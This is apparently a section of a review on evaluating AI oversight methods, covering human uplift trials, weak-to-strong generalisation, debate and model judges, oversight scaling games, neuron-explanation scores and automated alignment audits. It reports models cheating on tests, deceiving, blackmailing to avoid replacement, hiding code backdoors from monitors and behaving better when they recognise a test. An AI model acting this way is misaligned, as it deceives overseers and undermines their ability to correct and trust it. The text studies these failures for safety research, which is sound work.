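With unaided accuracy of 60%, the trial with 20 evaluators per arm has 80% power to detect a gain of about 13 percentage points. If the real gain is 5 points, the chance of a significant result is less than one in five. Any significant gain would also be an overestimate, because a measured gain must be at least about 9 points to be significant. A team that tests several ideas in small trials and pursues the one that does best should therefore expect that idea's measured advantage to shrink when the team repeats the test.

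A more detailed outcome measure can reveal effects that pass or fail misses. Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps depend on one another, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, but it suggests that the models helped people make progress.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. After watching volunteers try the procedure, its researchers decided that a detailed description of how AI changed people's work would be more useful than a yes-or-no test. This approach is good for finding out why people ignore a critique or misunderstand a debate, but it does not help a team choose between two forms of assistance whose effects differ by 5 points.

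At ten minutes per judgement, the trial in the worked example would take 960 hours of evaluators' time for a single comparison. Few teams could run a trial that size after every change to a model, so they might use small trials to fix obvious problems and look for large gains, and save the full trial for a method they are considering adopting.

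## Weaker models in place of human evaluators

A language model can supply thousands of judgements without anyone having to recruit, train or pay people. Researchers therefore often run oversight experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human evaluator and a stronger model stands in for the AI system that people may someday struggle to supervise. These experiments are useful only if a method that works for the weak model also works for people.

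### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the best-known version of this approach at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much initial training as the smallest. The experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on questions with true labels.
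2. The supervisor labels new questions and makes some mistakes.
3. Researchers train a large model, the strong student, on these flawed labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.
5. They test all three models on questions with known answers.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would repeat every mistake. But a large model may already have learned most of what the task requires, so that even flawed labels are enough to bring this ability out. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the student ends up better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured it by the performance gap recovered:

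performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. A student only as accurate as its supervisor scores zero, and a less accurate one scores below zero.

The share of the gap recovered becomes unstable when the gap is small. With 1,000 test questions, the 95% margin on the student's 72% is about 2.8 points, or 14% of the 20-point gap, even if the other two accuracies are exact. If the three accuracies were instead 78%, 79% and 80%, the student would have recovered 50% of the gap, but the margin on its accuracy would be 2.5 points, which is more than the whole gap. The 95% range for the share would then run from −76% to 176%. Researchers should therefore report all three accuracies along with the share.

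A badly trained ceiling also inflates the result. If poor training lowered the ceiling in the first example to 76%, the same student would appear to have recovered 75% of the gap. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison with a strong model trained directly on the limited set of true labels available. If that model scored 75%, it would be a better choice than the student, even though the student recovered 60% of the original gap.

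### Poor results on reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task. The third was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as reward models do in RLHF.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
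| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better results with large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | A gain of 10 to 20 percentage points |

Each task needed a different method. On the language questions, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. In chess, they trained a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to continue the conversations in the dataset, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

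When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy at reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Combining the extra training with stopping at the peak would have recovered 30% to 40% of the gap. But the researchers could find the peak only by using the true labels, which would not be available in real use.

In his 2024 talk, Leike said he cared much more about reward modelling than about the language questions. He took the poor results as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. Once models surpass the people who rate them, those people will be weak supervisors, and training on their ratings may leave much of the models' ability unused. He cautioned that he was reasoning only by analogy, because people differ from small models and could still usually judge a chatbot's answers.

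Another reason for caution is that the "true" labels in this task were people's preferences, so part of the ceiling may reflect skill at predicting raters' habits, such as a fondness for long answers. A student that chose the better answer would lose credit if raters had preferred a longer one. Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions. Their result shows that success on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict success on another, but it doesn't show how badly RLHF will work with human raters.

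### Weak judges with assistance

The supervisors in these experiments labelled questions without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate or consultancy would make weak judges more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the arguments, and four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, served as judges. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million calls to the models, far more than any human trial could manage.

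Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked even better. On questions with no hidden text, such as mathematics and general knowledge, debate helped GPT-3.5, had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

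Kenton and colleagues also had the consultant argue for the answer it chose itself, which the human trials of debate had not tested. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so rewarding it for convincing them could reinforce its mistakes. In the matching form of debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse when the choice was right but much better when it was wrong.

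A May 2026 study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models on programming and logic problems. One model wrote and defended a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the defence alone, and in the other two there was no significant difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

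The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule. Still, a team that tested only gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge would have concluded that a critic doesn't help, while a team that tested only Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge would have found a gain of nearly 16 points. Results for the same method can therefore differ between model judges, and whether people would agree with those judges is a separate question.

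### A common score for oversight methods

A worthless oversight method can still score well on judge accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a judge who believes whatever a model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

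They propose a score that measures how much a model gains by telling the truth. Researchers run each question twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and a false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. They can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the score is zero, because the model gains nothing by being honest.

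The score avoids the difficulty of deciding how often a consultant should lie, since it treats the honest and dishonest cases separately. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw 100 school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong answer:

| Help given to the judge | Agent score difference |
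|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |

Consultancy was far worse than no help. Debate's lead over no help is more modest than it may appear, since debate raised the average probability given to the true answer from about 81% to 85%. These figures follow from the fact that this version of the score equals 4p − 2, where p is that average probability, when the judge sees the same material whichever side the model takes. This condition holds for judging without help and for debates in which both sides speak at once. The experiment had only one judge and one fairly easy set of problems, and the researchers describe it as a demonstration.

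The score also relies on models that were told to argue for a false answer, and a model that lies for its own purposes might lie differently. An average can hide rare disasters, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the questions with the worst scores.

### Scaling curves for oversight

A method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to detect or prevent bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They had models play against one another and used the results to give each model one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini.

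They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play it, then rise linearly with general Elo, and flatten again once models play as well as the game allows.

Oversight gets easier with more capable models if the Guard's rating rises faster with general ability than the Houdini's. If 100 points of general ability add 80 points to the Guard's rating and 20 to the Houdini's, the Guard gains 60 points on its opponent when both models improve by 100 points. On one set of debate questions, the ratings of judges, who act as Guards, rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. When the Houdini had to hide a backdoor in a program, its rating rose faster than the Guard's. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at disguising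 it.

Engels and colleagues used the curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each succeed only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 general Elo points between the first Guard and the last Houdini, they estimated these success rates:

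- Debate: 51.7%
- Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor: 13.5%
- Backdoors in code: 10.0%
- A simulated escape from an AI company: 9.4%

The games differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show that debate is the best method. For example, a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. Chatbot Arena ratings are also a doubtful measure of general ability, because they come from people's preferences and a model can gain points by pleasing people. The curves are most useful for showing how a change in ability affects each side of the same game.

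### A strong model in place of the expert

In the experiments so far, researchers had answer keys. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two tasks without them: writing short stories and planning alignment research experiments. They used a strong model in place of a human expert whose time is scarce. Claude Opus 4.1 graded stories by the small model Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5.

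Ye and Benton first trained the writers directly on the experts' scores, which took up to around 100,000 gradings. This raised the scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. They called this gain the performance gap and tried to achieve it with fewer expert gradings. To do so, they took most of the training scores from a proxy grader based on the same model as the writer. When over-optimisation began, or at fixed intervals in some versions, they collected new comments and scores from the expert, updated the proxy and continued training.

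| Proxy grader | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer gradings |
| Trained on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer gradings, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer gradings |

Written comments mattered, because when the researchers trained a proxy only on the expert's numerical scores for stories, over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update.

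The research plans are another case where a small gap exaggerates differences. Recovering 39% of an 18-point gap instead of 35% is a difference of less than one point on the expert's scale, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. The larger gains from training the proxy are more convincing.

Recovering 100% of the gap means that the expert model scored the writer's research plans as highly as it would have if the writer had been trained directly on the expert's scores. It does not show that the plans were good. Leike's objection to sandwiching was that alignment researchers disagree too much for him to know whose labels to use. Using Opus 4.5 as the expert makes the experiment possible but leaves that objection unanswered.

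### How a small model's mistakes differ from a person's

A student model can avoid its supervisor's mistakes more easily when those mistakes are hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even though they were trained to match its labels. Future models may find human mistakes much easier to copy, because they will have read vast amounts of human writing. For example, a model that knows reviewers tend to trust well-commented code could learn to predict their approval instead of checking for bugs. Experiments with weak model supervisors would then overestimate how well future models avoid copying human mistakes.

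The students had also probably seen questions like those in the tests, with correct answers written by people. No such answers exist for tasks beyond human ability. To test whether this matters, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. The students still became much better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't depend entirely on having seen such answers.

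Differences between people and models could also make the experiments too pessimistic. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. In its simplest form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity of two models can be measured by how much more often they agree than they would if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of two-option questions would agree on 68% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak supervision when they were less similar to their supervisor, probably because the supervisor knew things the student did not. *The Capabilities and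 Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) partly supports this with a proof that the student's possible gain is limited by how much it disagrees with its supervisor. People may differ from a large model more than a small model does, and so have more to teach it.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine model judges they tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. If a team uses such a judge to compare two training methods, the method that produces answers more like the judge's could win for that reason alone. The problem may get worse, since Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike.

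People may also have to judge work unlike anything they learned from. In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor learned from one half of a dataset and labelled the other half. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead had the supervisor label data that differed from what it had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, like those a bad camera might cause, the student did worse than its weak supervisor.

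### Whether rankings carry over to people

Strong models often agree with human raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of human raters more often than individual raters did. But *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that such studies don't establish that smaller models are equally reliable. Agreement about which answer is better also doesn't show that a critique or debate will affect a model and a person in the same way. Suppose a person and a model are both 70% accurate without help. The person's accuracy might rise to 80% with critiques and 75% with debate, while the model improves more with debate than with critiques. Researchers who tested only the model would then choose the wrong method for people.

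The most direct evidence that weaker models can stand in for human evaluators comes from the prover-verifier game, where training a model to write solutions that convince a small model also made the solutions easier for people to check. This made Leike much more optimistic about running oversight experiments with small models, because researchers can try new ideas much faster. However, this is one success on school mathematics, and other training methods or harder subjects could give a different result.

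Studies of debate give mixed evidence on whether weaker models can stand in for human evaluators. Debate did better than consultancy in most of the human trials, and also with the model judges used by Kenton and colleagues. This agreement is weak evidence, because choosing at random between the two methods would match the human ranking half the time. Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026 that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not. A team that relied on the weaker models in that study would have missed debate's benefit to people.

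A better test would compare several methods on the same questions with both people and weak models. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, so a close match between the two groups' rankings would be hard to explain by luck. The test should include methods that might exploit human weaknesses, such as long explanations under a time limit, because models don't get tired or run out of time in the same way. If a method clearly helps the models but not the people, or the best method for one group is clearly worse for the other, weak models have failed as substitutes for people on that kind of task. Burns and colleagues suggested a more extreme check, in which eight- or nine-year-olds would supervise the strongest models to see whether the results resemble those with weak models.

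Researchers can also check a model evaluator while they are using it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a model rate every answer and people rate only a sample, with more human ratings where the model's ratings predict them less well. Suppose a model judge puts a new method 8 points ahead on 2,000 answers. On a random 200 of these, the judge puts it 7 points ahead, but people put it only 2 points ahead. The judge overstates the lead by about 5 points, and subtracting that from the overall lead reduces it from 8 points to 3. With only 200 human ratings, this correction is uncertain, and the new method might not be better.

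## Automated scores for explanations and behaviour

Kim's method still needs people to rate a sample of the answers, but a fully automated score needs no human ratings once researchers have set it up. Leike's example of such a local metric came from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

### Scoring explanations of neurons

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for every token the model reads. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by studying the text that activates it, which takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do this for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, in three steps:

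1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words related to Canada".
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and a new passage, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Software calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the score.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on the six words "She moved from Ottawa to Paris" are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1. Given the explanation "words related to Canada", GPT-4 might predict 10 for Ottawa and 0 for everything else, which would score 0.99. Given the explanation "cities", it might predict 10 for Paris as well, and the score would drop to 0.71.

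An explanation can predict when a neuron is active without capturing what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. Researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's predictions of the next token change:

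ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the fixed average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A score of zero means the explanation is no more useful than the fixed average. This test takes a lot of computing, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. Because an explanation could predict activations well but mean nothing to a human reader, they also confirmed that people preferred explanations with higher scores.

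Most explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (well under 1%) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models.

Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. More capable models also wrote better explanations, though even GPT-4's were worse than people's. Scores also rose when the researchers trained the explained model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

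A much larger gain came from changing what GPT-4 had to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The scores rose because the search selected directions that are easy to explain, not because GPT-4 got better at explaining. The model being explained may make little use of those directions.

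A team comparing two ways of writing explanations should therefore use the same neurons, passages and predicting model for both. A higher score is then some evidence that the explanations have improved. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that researchers who can both write and score explanations automatically can start optimising the score. But he also worried about the score, because a model makes the predictions instead of a person, and he did not think that simply maximising the score would give researchers what they wanted.

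### High scores for inaccurate explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron, whether or not these fitted the explanation. They then calculated two measures:

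- Precision is the share of fitting examples that activated the neuron.
- Recall is the share of activating examples that fitted the explanation.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. About a third of the text that should have activated these neurons did not, and half of the text that did activate them was not covered by their explanations. One neuron, labelled "days of the week", responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another.

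Huang and colleagues describe how such an explanation can still score well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the prediction is right for them. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 1% of all passages do, there is a 95% chance that none of the five does and the half-wrong explanation gets a perfect score.

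Among the 300 neurons, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so it could not be used to identify the most accurate of the top explanations. However, all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a correlation that exists across the full range. The score may still separate good explanations from very bad ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", for example, the model should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has when the prompt contains 1998 should make the model answer 1999. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. Information about the year may be spread over many neurons, in which case an explanation of any single neuron would fail this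 test however well it was written.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing an explanation method on artificial components whose correct explanations they already know. Atkinson and Feucht describe one such method, SASC, which recovered 88% of the known descriptions. This fell to about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text SASC could use. They suspect these figures are too high, because the text came from the same dataset as the descriptions.

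### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason short explanations fit them badly. Researchers have since turned to the features that sparse autoencoders find. An autoencoder expresses internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers can directly measure how accurately the sum reproduces the original activity and how few features it needs, but they can improve both scores without finding out whether the features are useful for anything.

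*SAEBench* (2025) added tests of what people can do with the features. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges features in a hierarchy, was much better at separating concepts but reproduced the internal activity slightly less accurately. A team that chose its design by accuracy of reproduction would have rejected it. According to the paper, the field had mostly focused on the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features.

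The newer tests are also proxy metrics, and the field came to depend on them. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, researchers typically propose a small change to the design, show that it improves some of these scores, and build on whichever version scores best. If a test ranks designs incorrectly, each round adds to the error.

To check the tests, the researchers use an artificial model whose internal activity they built from about 16,000 known features, so they know the right answer, as with a planted flaw. They train a range of autoencoders on it, calculate how well each recovers the true features, and compare this with its score on six of the tests. A test that failed here would be hard to trust on a real language model, but one that passed might still fail there, because nobody knows a real model's features and the model may not be organised so neatly.

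### How an automated audit scores behaviour

Researchers can check an explanation of a neuron against the neuron's activations, but they have no comparable check for properties such as how deceptive a model is. Developers increasingly assess these properties with automated audits, in which language models both run the tests and score the results.

Leike describes the procedure in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model about to be shut down unless it harms people. The agent talks to the model under test and tries to make it misbehave. A separate judge model then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. Petri, a widely used audit that Fronsdal and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. Researchers have used it to score models from 0 to 10, where a lower score means safer behaviour.

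In AuditBench, researchers knew which fault the investigator should find. In an ordinary audit nobody knows what faults the model has, so the score depends on the judge's opinion. It also depends on how good the auditing agent is. If a better agent finds ways to make the model lie that the old one missed, the score might rise from 2 to 4 although the model hasn't changed. To compare this year's model with last year's, a developer therefore has to audit both with the same agent, scenarios and judge.

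### Anthropic's audit results

Leike calls automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. Early in 2025 he was getting nervous about what reinforcement learning was doing to models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release.

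The audit scores then improved considerably within six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike reports that fixed tests and users' impressions were consistent with these results.

He concludes that simple changes to training can be very effective. His main example is agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions, such as blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic added example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward models. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of agentic misalignment was essentially zero.

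This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the behaviour in situations like the ones it tested. It is weaker evidence that the company's models became safer in general, because the same kind of scenario guided both the training and the test. Comparisons between companies need even more caution, because if the judge was a Claude model, it could have favoured Claude through the preference for similar models that Goel and colleagues measured.

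Some people who agree that models have improved still disagree about how reassuring this is. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but argues that the improvement is not enough for the higher stakes. If the rate of harmful actions halves while people give models ten times as many tasks, the number of harmful actions still rises fivefold.

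Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how far opinions have diverged. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Leike does not dispute this and writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

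A reader who replied to Leike's post argued that the scores themselves may be unreliable if closely related models run the experiments, choose what to plot and read the transcripts, because the models may all miss the same thing. Human science corrects many of its errors because different groups make different mistakes. Leike writes that Claude already does most of his team's transcript reading. An audit in which related models play the agent, the target and the judge has the same weakness, and running more audits would not reduce it.

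### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that somebody is testing it. Suppose it recognises a share a of the audit scenarios. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that two versions of a model behave perfectly in any scenario they recognise as a test. Version A recognises 20% of the scenarios as tests and misbehaves in 5% of those it takes to be real, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4%. Version B recognises 80% as tests and misbehaves in 10% of those it takes to be real, so its measured rate is 2%. Version B looks twice as safe, but it would misbehave twice as often with real users.

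Anthropic saw signs of test recognition in its own models and used white-box methods to estimate how much it affected the scores. With such methods, researchers can, for example, suppress the internal activity linked to being tested and check whether the model behaves worse. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic also found and removed a training dataset that had caused a lot of test recognition. The final model recognised tests much less often and misbehaved less.

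This combination is reassuring because, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, recognising fewer tests should raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. The rate fell instead, so less test recognition can't explain the improvement. Leike's best guess is that test recognition affected Anthropic's scores, but only slightly compared with the progress they showed. He does not make the same claim about other companies' models.

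The argument assumes that Anthropic could tell when the model recognised a test. A model might stop mentioning the test in its reasoning without becoming less aware of it, and white-box methods may not detect every form of awareness. Making scenarios more realistic is meant to keep the model from recognising the test in the first place, and Anthropic's researchers applied a realism measure to staged audits for this purpose.

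### Automated alignment researchers

Once software can score alignment, AI agents can try to improve the score without waiting for people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried this for ten known alignment failures. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and Wen with the University of California, Berkeley.

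For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small openly available model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code for violations before each run.

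For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each one:

safety headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of its headroom. The formula resembles the performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of a strong model's best accuracy. The researchers combined the benchmark results by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%. A method that doesn't improve one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

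| Failure | Behaviour tested | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
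| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Covertly or harmfully gaining an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages show progress on each failure, but they don't reliably show which failure is hardest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differ from row to row. A perfect score may also be impossible on a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key.

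Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability, which they measured with tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's score. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model could therefore drop from 70% to 65% and still pass. The tests also did not cover some abilities that the training might have harmed, such as programming.

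### Whether the gains carried over

For each of the ten failures, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. In every case, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The variety of visible benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not improve results elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They ran Petri audits for that purpose, with conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters.

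The best method on the benchmarks was sometimes not the best on the audit. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel. These methods matched or beat ordinary ones on the benchmarks. On Petri, however, the novel method was much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy, differences that the benchmarks did not show.

In other experiments, the agents worked on much larger models and tried to improve the Petri scores directly. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, and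 the researchers rejected versions that recognised more often that they were being tested or refused more harmless requests.

This result is striking, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5's version. The researchers chose it for its Petri score and then used the same score to compare it with the released model, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The released model also had to be safe in many respects that these ten scores don't cover. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model may still have to go through.

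### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers carried out each idea and scored the result the same way they scored an agent's method.

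For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost roughly $128, not counting the graphics processors. A person paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People submitted an idea without seeing any results, whereas the agents could test an idea, look at its score and revise the idea. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, and scores contain some noise. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above the average. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Researchers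 who could see that an idea had failed this check might have fixed it.

A fairer test would give people the same feedback and number of attempts. The study does provide some evidence on the narrower question of whether agents need a person to point them in the right direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea scored about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same research literature, so neither group worked without human ideas.

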